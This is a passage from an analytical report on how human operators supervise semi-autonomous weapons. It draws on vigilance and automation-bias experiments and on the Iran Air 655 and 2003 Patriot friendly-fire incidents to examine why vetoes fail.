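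In an early experiment, researchers automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts, and then let it fail. People with poor situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. How much awareness participants lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept while the system was working. The researchers suspected causes including lapses of attention, poorer feedback and the shift from working actively to receiving information passively.

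A small delay of this kind would make a veto too late. In the earlier example, an operator needed 7 seconds to stop a munition during an 8-second dive, including 3 seconds to understand the picture. If an operator who has not been following events needs 5 seconds to understand it, the total rises to 9 seconds and the munition hits the truck.

Puscas describes Endsley's "automation conundrum," in which the more reliable the automation is, the less likely its overseers are to have the critical information and be able to take over when it fails. An operator who has seen only correct identifications has had no practice at spotting a wrong one. Frequent false alarms, by contrast, cause operators to trust the system too little. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, written with the Red Cross, SIPRI (2020) warns that operators of error-prone systems may ignore correct information or override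 the system without good reason.

SIPRI suggests that it may be better to keep people in direct remote control of targeting, except where human reactions are too slow, as in missile defence. This follows fairly directly from the navigation experiment. An operator who has chosen the target has already studied it, while one who waits for an announced attack has to begin studying the target then.

### Attention on long watches

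During the Second World War, British aircrew searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines by watching radar screens for small blips. They were trained and had every reason to pay attention, but according to *Workload Transition*, they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

Shalev explains in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* that Mackworth wanted to find the best shift length for these operators. In the laboratory, people watched a six-inch pointer step around a clock-like dial and reported the occasional double step. Their performance fell after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on results could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

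*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of vigilance research, reproduces results from three laboratories that showed observers about 30 signals an hour. In one, the detection rate fell from about 85% to 75%. In the other two, it fell from roughly 70% to just above 50%, over 80 minutes in one and two hours in the other.

The decline can start sooner. *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense* puts the usual onset within 15 minutes, and within 8 in very demanding tasks. Rann and Almor (2025), in *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, had 123 people do a detection task while steering in a driving simulator. Performance declined on some measures within sessions of about 12 minutes, and the pattern also depended on how quickly the targets came. *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk* describes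 lapses in both quiet periods and sudden rushes among controllers, whose shifts regularly exceed six hours.

Weapon operators differ from these groups, and some of the differences put them at a disadvantage. A usable weapon would propose far fewer than thirty wrong targets an hour, and rarer signals can be harder to catch. In a 1969 experiment described in the 75-year review, Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six disks every two seconds and asked them to report when one was slightly larger. The odd disk appeared in between 2% and 36% of the rows, and people caught a smaller share of the odd disks when they were rarer. But if a munition alerts the operator to its attacks, the operator doesn't have to notice a faint blip. The laboratory results apply best to events the software doesn't flag, such as people walking into the target area.

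A falling detection rate can have more than one cause, and the remedy depends on which it is. Psychologists separate two of them with signal detection theory. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well someone can tell signals from everything else. The criterion is how sure that person wants to be before responding. Researchers can estimate sensitivity from two rates:

d′ = z(share of signals caught) − z(share of false alarms)

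Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Suppose an operator at the start of a watch stops 84% of wrong attacks but also 16% of correct ones. The z values are 1 and −1, so d′ is 2. Two hours later the operator stops only 69% of wrong attacks. If the operator now stops 7% of correct attacks, d′ is still 2, and the operator has become more reluctant to intervene. If the operator still stops 16% of correct attacks, d′ has fallen to 1.5, and the operator has become worse at telling wrong attacks from correct ones.

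In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory found that observers grew more reluctant to report a signal over time, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that observers grew less sensitive to it, and the dispute continues. Observers may also stop looking for a while. Different instructions might correct an operator's reluctance to intervene, and a clearer picture might restore sensitivity, but an operator who is looking away needs an alarm or a break. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline in detection. An army could cheaply do the same if a second operator covered the breaks.

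### Warnings and displays of uncertainty

Operators can benefit from seeing how uncertain the software is. Puscas cites research in which this information improved people's performance, including when they had to take over from the machine. SIPRI suggests showing the estimated accuracy of information, with colours to make it easier to grasp. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* argues that interfaces that conceal uncertainty or limit the override make intervention "more symbolic than substantive". The operator also needs to know what a colour or number refers to, because a green mark for a good match with a launcher's shape could easily look like permission to attack.

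Alerts can direct attention to unusual cases if they come early enough. *Edge-Native, Behavior-Adaptive Drone System for Wildlife Monitoring* (2025) describes a civilian drone whose display turns yellow as a vigilance score approaches a set limit, then turns red and chimes once when the score passes it. If the score stays above the limit for more than ten seconds, a prompt starts flashing. These steps are meant to keep people from tiring of alarms, but on a munition with an 8-second dive, the prompt would start flashing after impact.

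The software must also recognize that a case is unusual. One expert whom Puscas interviewed proposed systems that can tell the operator "I do not know". This message would help with a truck that fits two categories almost equally well, but it will not appear if the software gives the drilling rig a high score as a launcher.

Operators can also receive warnings by touch. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), 18 people monitored ground vehicles and drones for hazards using visual cues, touch cues or both. Touch cues, with or without visual cues, raised overall awareness above the visual-only level without adding workload. Participants rated their own awareness, so the result is better evidence that they felt informed than that they would have caught a wrong target.

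### When more information makes errors harder to catch

Showing the operator separate verdicts from independent sensors seems a useful safeguard, because a disagreement, such as the camera indicating a launcher when the radar does not, gives the operator a reason to look again. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested the same idea by asking 240 people to judge whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI system that used photographs and technical specifications. Some participants saw only the system's combined verdict, while others also saw its verdict from each source. The advice was right 75% of the time, whether or not the two sources agreed.

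| Participants' response | Combined verdict only | Separate verdicts also shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sources agreed: followed correct advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Sources agreed: overrode wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Sources disagreed: followed correct advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Sources disagreed: overrode wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Participants treated agreement as proof and made almost no use of disagreement. They had at least 20 seconds for each car, more than the munition's operator has for the truck. Separate verdicts might be more useful on a weapon than they were in the experiment, because Mishra and colleagues deliberately made agreement uninformative. Agreement between truly independent sensors should be evidence that they are right, but a camera and a radar that both respond to a long, thin shape can make the same mistake about a drilling mast.

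Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict and telling people what the conflict means for reliability. Operators would probably soon learn that no warning means the sensors agree, so this might weaken the effect without removing it.

Written explanations had a similar weakness in the same experiment. People followed correct advice more often when it was explained (74.6% with explanations and 69.9% without), but they did not override wrong advice more often (37.7% with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be chance). Overall accuracy rose because the system was usually right. A weapon's supervisor has a veto for the cases in which the system is wrong, and the explanations did not measurably help people in those cases.

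Explanations can do harm. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, written reasoning from the AI made people significantly more likely to accept its wrong suggestions, while highlighting the relevant text had no clear effect. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues in which longer explanations made 301 people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

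*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports more encouraging research, in which explanations reduced blind acceptance, but only if checking the advice became easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. For the drilling rig, a paragraph on why the vehicle resembles a launcher would probably not meet that condition. A close-up of the mast beside a picture of a real launch rail might, because the operator could compare the two at a glance.

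### Training and staffing

Operators also need to know how their weapon tends to fail. John Hawley, a US Army specialist in human–machine interaction cited by SIPRI, wants training to cover the system's limits and the rare cases that confuse it. He calls an operator without proper training "a warm body at the system's control station". Training also has to continue, because people lose skills they don't use.

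Instructors can create rare cases by injecting faults into an exercise, for example by labelling a drilling rig as a launcher. Telling the operators afterwards who caught the fault gives them the kind of feedback that helped in Mackworth's experiments. But if a fault appears every few minutes, Baddeley and Colquhoun's results suggest that operators will catch a larger share than they would in the field, where errors are rarer.

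Another remedy is to add people. SIPRI cites a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number needed to supervise robots safely:

people = vehicles + payloads + 1

The extra person is a safety officer. If each munition's camera counts as one payload, a single munition needs three people and five munitions need eleven. The earlier fan-out example needed only one person for five machines, but Murphy and Burke wanted enough people to notice when something was going wrong, with separate people watching the targets, the surroundings and the machine.

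## Why operators let wrong targets through

Adding operators helps only if they act on what they see. An operator may have enough time, a working abort control and a clear picture of a truck-mounted drilling rig, and still let the munition strike it because the display labels it a launcher.

### Two kinds of error

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error, which Skitka calls omission and commission in *Automation*, a report for NASA. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong recommendation without checking it, or despite contradictory information.

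Suppose the munition finds a real launcher with two farm workers walking towards it. If the software flags only vehicles and the operator overlooks the workers, that is an omission error. Accepting the label "launcher" on the drilling rig is a commission error.

The term "commission error" is confusing when the operator has only a veto, because the operator can commit one by doing nothing. This probably affects how people assign blame. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites several studies in which people blamed harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcome was the same. An operator who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to withhold approval if the weapon needs it, but a reason to let the attack go ahead if they have only a veto.

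### The cockpit experiments

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment in 1999. Eighty students used a basic flight simulator, keeping a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and a set of gauges. They pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge went into the red. Half also had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told this group that the map and gauges were always right but that the aid could be wrong.

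Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Both groups watched the same gauges for the same length of time, so ordinary loss of vigilance cannot explain the gap. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

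Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for those without it. An army that tested a weapon's software only on average accuracy would see a similar improvement and could overlook the errors the software introduced.

The students relied on the aid even though they underestimated it, thinking it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds.

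Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the alert system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other signs of a fire. Nearly all of them shut down the engine, although they wrote in a questionnaire afterward that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

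People who make a commission error may not look at the contradictory evidence, may see it and discount it, or may look at it without taking it in.

### Missiles, aircraft and drone strikes

In 2004, Mary Cummings presented results from a test of a similar aid on a weapons task. The US Navy was planning a Tomahawk missile that controllers could redirect in flight, and someone would have to choose which missile to send against a new target. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain describe how 64 engineering students made this choice using a printed table, once with the computer's three ranked suggestions and once without. Half of the students received intelligence in their briefing that the computer could not take into account and that made its top suggestion wrong.

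The students decided significantly faster with the suggestions but were no more accurate overall. When the suggestion was wrong, they gave significantly more wrong answers than when it was right, and they took no longer to decide. The lack of hesitation is worrying for a weapon with a veto, because hesitating often gives an operator time to notice a mistake. The experiment was small and each student made only two decisions. Even so, the designers dropped the suggestions from the next prototype and kept only the list of missiles that could reach the target.

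Horowitz and Kahn ran a much larger test in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; published in a journal in 2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of their wings and tail, with 7 or 10 seconds for each aircraft. After answering, respondents usually received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could then change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

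How often people changed their answers after AI advice depended on how much they knew about AI. Those with the least knowledge and experience did so in about 20% of cases. The rate rose to 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident. The rates include changes that corrected a mistake as well as changes that introduced one, so they measure reliance on the advice rather than error.

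In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Army academy at West Point did the same task. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had also attended university. In the easier rounds, where the picture was clear enough to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians, after adjusting for factors such as age, sex and practice scores.

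The cadets also paid more attention to how well the adviser had been tested. They changed 8.5% of their answers when the adviser had finished extensive testing and 4.6% when it was still in testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the cadets' results but acknowledge that their study cannot prove it.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes drone-strike simulations in which people often followed the machine. Participants saw eight aerial pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. They then saw one picture again without its symbol and had to remember which it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, 135 people in a laboratory reversed 58%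 of their identifications, and 423 people online reversed 67%. Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72% to 54% in the laboratory and from 65% to 41% online.

The researchers had reminded participants that errors could kill children, and the robot had introduced itself as fallible. The robot's appearance made little difference. Participants still reversed 65% of their identifications in response to a machine that gave its judgments only in a text box.

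### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Did people decide before seeing the advice? | Could they check it? | How often they followed it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skitka's students | No | Yes, on accurate gauges | 65% of wrong instructions |
| Kahn's civilians | Yes | Yes | About 18% of the time when it was wrong |
| Kahn's cadets | Yes | Yes | About 8% of the time when it was wrong |
| Holbrook's two groups | Yes | No, the symbol had gone | 58% and 67% of random disagreements |

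People resisted wrong advice best when they had formed their own view first and could still check it. This pattern is plausible, although the tasks are too different for a strict comparison. Holbrook's participants had formed a view but had nothing to check it against. Skitka's students could check, but the aid's instruction came first and they also had to handle a joystick. The munition's operator is in a worse position than either group, because the announcement of the attack comes before the operator has formed a view and the picture may not be clear enough to show whether the target is right.

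People also make the opposite mistake, rejecting a machine's advice even when it deserves their trust, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44% of trials and civilians in 45%. They conclude that whatever protected the cadets from wrong advice did not make them more willing to accept correct advice.

Those figures probably exaggerate the distrust, because Kahn and colleagues counted advice as followed only if the person changed their answer. They report 516 trials for the cadets, close to the 524 easier rounds in which cadets should have received AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9). The count therefore seems to include rounds in which a cadet was already right and the AI agreed, so there was nothing to change. It would also include rounds in which a cadet was already wrong and so could not switch to a wrong answer,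 which makes the rates of following wrong advice look too low.

Evidence on experience is just as mixed. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* concludes from aviation that even highly trained users are susceptible to automation bias. In *AISIM* (2025), doctors diagnosing scans had 3.8 times the odds of giving an AI tool's answer when they could see its suggestions, even if its top three were all wrong. General practitioners and specialist radiologists did not differ significantly.

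Experienced users of AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer, seem to let more actions through automatically but also interrupt more often, according to Anthropic research cited in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). This would be a sensible way to supervise a weapon if the operator could tell which attacks were doubtful, but a drilling rig that the system had given a high score as a launcher would not stand out.

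### Workload, time, reliability and rank

Each check takes effort, and people put in less when there are many. In the MIT drone experiment, nearly all the attacks on cancelled targets came in the busier sessions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports about AI agents and found that problems with human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking, sometimes because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

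Operators who receive many approval prompts may start approving them without reading. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes this as "approval fatigue". Even if an army prevents operators from switching the prompts off, it cannot make them read each one. An enemy might deliberately cause this fatigue by setting out cheap decoys that trigger many prompts.

The effect of time pressure is harder to isolate. People in the nine-country survey followed AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but parts of the aircraft could also be hidden in those rounds. Someone who can't see the tail has good reason to take advice even with plenty of time.

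Operators are more likely to make both kinds of error when the automation has a good record. Kahn and colleagues quote a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. This is consistent with Endsley's automation conundrum.

Skitka suggested that people conform to a computer because they treat it as an authority figure. Holbrook's results point more to perceived competence, because participants who rated the robot as more intelligent were more likely to give way to it. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) compared a machine directly with a person. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked with either a robot or a human adviser, and then weighed soldiers' lives against civilians' in an imaginary war. After the adviser recommended minimizing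 total deaths, 49% of the robot's group and 48% of the human's group changed their answer. The question had no correct answer and every cadet received advice, so the study cannot show how many changes were mistakes or how many would have happened without the advice.

A commander's rank could add to the pressure. Cummings and Guerlain point out that if a higher authority orders the use of a particular missile, the controller can carry out the order without evaluating the alternatives. Similarly, an operator who vetoes an attack on a target from a commander's approved list contradicts the commander as well as the software.

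### When most vetoes are mistakes

Wrong proposals may be so rare that even a careful operator's vetoes are usually mistakes. Suppose a weapon proposes 1,000 attacks, of which 20 are wrong, and the operator vetoes 60% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. The operator correctly vetoes 12 attacks, lets the other 8 wrong ones go ahead, and mistakenly vetoes 49 right ones, so about one veto in five is correct.

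If better software makes only 2 wrong proposals in 1,000 and the operator's skill stays the same, the operator makes about 51 vetoes, of which on average 1.2, or about 2%, are correct. The commander and the operator both see the operator repeatedly letting real launchers escape, and the operator begins to doubt the next veto before making it.

Operators also hear much more about wrong vetoes than about wrong attacks. A launcher spared by a veto may fire again an hour later, and everyone learns that the veto was a mistake. If the munition destroys a drilling rig mistaken for a launcher, the army may record a destroyed launcher and never discover the error. The easiest way for an operator to reduce complaints is therefore to veto less.

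The third column below shows what happens if the operator does so. If the operator can still distinguish right from wrong proposals as well as before (a d′ of 1.9 in signal detection theory) but now vetoes only 1% of the right ones, the operator catches about a third of the wrong ones.

| Per 1,000 proposals | 20 wrong | 2 wrong | 20 wrong, reluctant operator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct vetoes | 12 | 1.2 | 6.7 |
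| Mistaken vetoes | 49 | 49.9 | 9.8 |
| Share of vetoes that are correct | 20% | 2% | 41% |
| Wrong attacks that go ahead | 8 | 0.8 | 13.3 |

The reluctant operator looks twice as accurate but lets through 13 wrong attacks, compared with the original operator's 8. An army that judges operators by the share of their vetoes that are correct would therefore reward them for letting wrong attacks through.

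Better software still helps, because with only 2 wrong proposals, even an operator who never vetoes lets through fewer wrong attacks than a diligent operator with the worse software. But the army loses most of the benefit of having an operator, without any visible failure.

Whether 50 mistaken vetoes are too many depends on how much harm they do. With 20 wrong proposals, there are about 4 mistaken vetoes for every correct one, so vetoing is worthwhile on average if a wrong attack is more than 4 times as bad as a missed target. With 2 wrong proposals, a wrong attack has to be about 42 times as bad. That condition may be easy to meet over farmland, where the munition can often circle and look again, but on a warship under missile attack, one mistaken veto could get the crew killed.

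### Do the proposed cures work?

Some evidence suggests that training makes operators less likely to follow wrong instructions. In a second experiment, Skitka gave 144 students the same kind of simulator and aid, again with six unannounced events and six wrong instructions. Some students learned that they could check the aid's instructions, and others that they must. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. The first group followed an average of 3.84 wrong instructions, the second 3.31 and the third 2.59. Only the third group's improvement was statistically significant, and none of the training reduced omission errors. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction had no effect on either type of error.

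Explaining the errors therefore reduced commission errors by about a third. If the same reduction applied to the example with 20 wrong proposals, 5 or 6 wrong attacks would go ahead instead of 8. However, the students took the test right after the training, and an operator might have to remember the training for months.

Warning operators that the software can err does less than showing them how it errs. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), participants classified samples of dark and light cells. On one type of sample, where the AI gave wrong advice, the error rate was 35% for people without a warning, 32% for people with one, and 4% for people who worked without AI. The warning helped more in a later phase, when the rates for the same three groups were 24%, 15% and 6%.

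Holding operators accountable may not make them more careful. Mosier, Skitka and Heers told some airline-type pilots in a simulator that they would be accountable for their performance, and found no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable. Putting the operator's name in the log resembles telling pilots they would be accountable, which had no significant effect. It could even lead operators to let more wrong targets through if commanders ask them to explain only their vetoes.

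A forced delay is meant to make people think before they accept advice. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced overreliance on AI, but the task was planning healthy meals. An approval system can impose a delay because the munition keeps circling. An operator who needs 7 seconds of an 8-second dive can't spare 2 for a delay, so any delay would have to come before the dive begins.

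Designers could also ask the operator to classify the truck before the software's label appears. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026) found that people matched faces much less accurately when an AI aid was wrong, and cites preliminary evidence that deciding first reduces this overreliance. But Holbrook's participants also decided first, and still deferred in most cases. This would probably work best where the picture is good enough for the operator to be sure. It also suits systems that need the operator's approval better than those that only allow a veto, because the operator learns the software's recommendation as soon as an attack is announced.

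A second reviewer should, in theory, catch many of the wrong proposals that the first misses. If two operators each catch 60% of wrong proposals independently and either can veto, together they catch 84%. About 3 of the 20 wrong proposals would go ahead, compared with 8 under one operator, but mistaken vetoes would nearly double, from 49 to about 96. If both operators had to agree on a veto, they would stop only 36% of the wrong proposals, and about 13 would go ahead, more than with one operator.

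Skitka's second experiment found no such benefit. Forty-eight students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, and the pairs made as many errors of both kinds as the students working alone. The partners were not independent, because they watched the same screen and saw the same instructions. The partner who was not flying also had to solve multiplication problems, which represented a co-pilot's other duties. A reviewer in another room who saw the raw picture without the software's label or the first operator's verdict would come closer to the independence that the calculation assumes, but Skitka did not test that arrangement.

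## How human supervision worked in combat

On 3 July 1988, two American warships near the Strait of Hormuz tracked the same Iranian airliner. Operators on USS Sides thought it was a civilian flight, and their captain decided it was no threat. The crew of USS Vincennes, about 18 nautical miles away, mistook it for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

The Sides had its own radar and crew, so it could have acted as an independent second reviewer, but its crew's opinion never reached the captain of the Vincennes.

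### Iran Air Flight 655

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that could automate everything from tracking a target to firing at it. But Captain Will Rogers had to approve the attack on the airliner by turning a firing key.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony. The tapes show that the airliner climbed steadily until the missiles hit it.

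| Time (GMT) | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported or did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 06:47 | Aircraft 47 nautical miles away, leaving Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airport | Some operators believed they heard reports of an F-4 or F-14 |
| 06:50 | 6,160 feet at 34 miles | An operator reported a transponder code linked to Iranian F-14s |
| 06:51 | 7,000 feet at 29 miles | The ship got permission to fire at 20 miles, after a warning; an officer called out "possible COMAIR" (commercial aircraft) |
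| 06:52 | 10,000 feet at 20 miles | Rogers held fire |
| 06:53 | 11,230 feet at 16 miles | Soon afterwards, an operator began reporting that the aircraft was descending |
| 06:54 | 12,950 feet at 10 miles | Rogers fired two missiles |

The F-14 code came from a mistake with the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which queries an aircraft's transponder. An operator selected the airliner as it took off but left his IFF readout aimed at the airport for almost 90 seconds. The investigators thought the equipment could have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. Aegis never recorded that code for the airliner and could not identify types of aircraft. But a crew member labeled the airliner "F-14" on the ship's large screen, where others could easily have thought the label came from Aegis.

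The large screen could not show altitude in real time, but a small readout on each console could. Rogers did not normally use his readout and relied on his air-defence adviser. The adviser's console showed the correct, rising altitude, but he passed on the reports of a descent without checking them because, he later testified, he "had no reason to doubt them".

The investigators could not fully explain those reports. They suspected that the operator, under stress and convinced that he was watching an attack, unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief. He may also have read out the distance, which was falling, as the altitude. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, traces the risk of such errors to the design of Aegis. In the 1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which made the system, pushed for an indicator to show whether an aircraft was climbing or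 descending. Without one, operators had to compare successive altitudes in their heads or on paper.

A third explanation is that crew members looked up the airliner by the first track number Aegis had used for it and got data for another aircraft. Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway's reconstruction suggests that the system replaced that number, 4474, with one from the Sides, and that 4474 then passed to a US Navy aircraft that was coming in to land. Fogarty's team ruled out a mix-up of track numbers, but its own timeline supports part of Dotterway's account. At 06:52 an operator called up 4474 for five seconds, when the number belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. One crew member later remembered the airliner's speed as 445 knots, although Aegis had recorded about 380.

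Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. Checking the altitude would have taken a few seconds, but he was also fighting Iranian gunboats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots had thrown books and equipment around the control room. His screen was set to show the boats. When the officer called out "possible COMAIR", Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it.

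He also took the airliner's silence as a sign of hostility. The ship broadcast nine warnings, but only four were on the international distress frequency, and the investigators thought the pilots were probably too busy after take-off to monitor it. The warnings did not clearly identify the aircraft they were meant for. They also placed the ship in international waters, whereas *Machine Failing* puts it in Iranian territorial waters.

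Senior officers disagreed about how much the false reports of a descent mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the adviser's last report "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, because an unidentified aircraft was still flying straight at the ship and could have attacked from its true altitude. Fogarty's team concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data from Aegis. On that view, the crew wrongly trusted one another's reports over the system's data, which is the opposite of automation bias.

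The captain of the Sides saw the same aircraft climb through 11,000 feet. He decided it was no threat because of its course, the lack of any fighter radar signal, past experience, and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships. His task was easier because the aircraft was not heading for his ship and he was not in a gun battle. Two of his crew remembered reporting a civilian flight to their tactical officer, who did not remember hearing the report. The Vincennes had taken tactical control of the Sides about three minutes before it fired, but being able to give the Sides orders did not ensure that the Vincennes would hear of any doubts aboard her.

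### The Patriot and the British Tornado

According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), the US Army's Patriot air defence system fires in semi-automatic mode only if an operator approves, but in automatic mode it fires unless the operator vetoes it. The operator can abort a missile in flight in both modes.

Before Patriot entered service in 1984, Hawley, an Army psychologist, worked on studies that supported keeping it out of automatic mode against ordinary aircraft. The Army had adapted that mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in much more crowded airspace, where software has more chances to mistake something else for a missile.

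Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight towards them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), they had about one minute to decide. They fired and killed both men in the Tornado.

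One minute is much longer than the munition's 8-second dive, but the crew had little information that contradicted the symbol. The software used a broad profile based on anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have, and the descending Tornado fitted it. Like a real missile, the Tornado did not answer the IFF query. Its transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that gave the aircrew no warning.

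The battery could not use a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded the codes. Part of its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. They therefore lacked the wider picture that might have identified the aircraft as friendly.

If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Waiting could have been fatal if the missile had been real, so the crew needed a reason to suspect a false alarm, and their training had not focused on recognizing false alarms. *Machine Failing* cites Scharre's account that earlier tests had shown the system could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but that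 the Army had neither fixed the problem nor taught operators about it. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules.

It is unclear whether this battery was in automatic or semi-automatic mode. The Ministry of Defence calls its operation "autonomous", but means that the battery was working without its headquarters, not firing automatically. The ministry says the crew decided to fire and then launched, which fits semi-automatic mode. But Hawley writes that the Army had adopted automatic mode after the 1991 Gulf War, and that commanders changed their procedures after the Tornado's loss so that the system "could remain" in that mode.

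### The second Patriot shootdown

The change was meant to let commanders check a target again before the next shot. Previously, the weapon could fire unless someone vetoed it. After the change, batteries were still in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so the software could select a target but could not fire until someone in effect approved the shot by returning a launcher to ready.

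On 2 April a battery in central Iraq reported an incoming missile, and the command centre accepted the report. A second battery, closer to the front, then detected what seemed to be the same missile and concluded that the missile was aimed at it. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's finding that the matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident" that the threat was real.

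There was no missile. When Patriot radars worked close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create false missile tracks, which *Machine Failing* calls "ghost tracks". Interference between the two batteries' radars could have misled both, so they did not provide independent evidence.

The tactical director at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley believes the director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The first available launcher fired. With no missile to find, the interceptor's seeker picked up a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its carrier, and the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

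Central Command's summary, quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, suggests that, contrary to Hawley's account, the command centre intended to fire, because staff "had to quickly launch a countermissile". But the summary also describes an order to bring the battery "to launch status", which fits Hawley's account. If Hawley is right, the new safeguard failed because the same order meant both "get ready" and "fire", so the director approved the launch without realizing it.

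The crew could still have aborted the interceptors. An Army board decided that the crew had enough evidence to do so and recommended a reprimand for the director. Hawley considered this unfair and an example of hindsight bias. To abort them in flight, someone would have had to reject a target that two batteries and a command centre had just agreed on. Central Command decided against disciplinary action.

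### What Patriot crews had learned to expect

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and probably stopped every one. They also engaged the two friendly aircraft, so the crews were right to fire in nine of 11 engagements.

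However, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period. If the software mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would report about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong. The board observed that the largely automatic procedures, and the training to trust the software, suited a heavy missile attack much better than a sky full of friendly aircraft.

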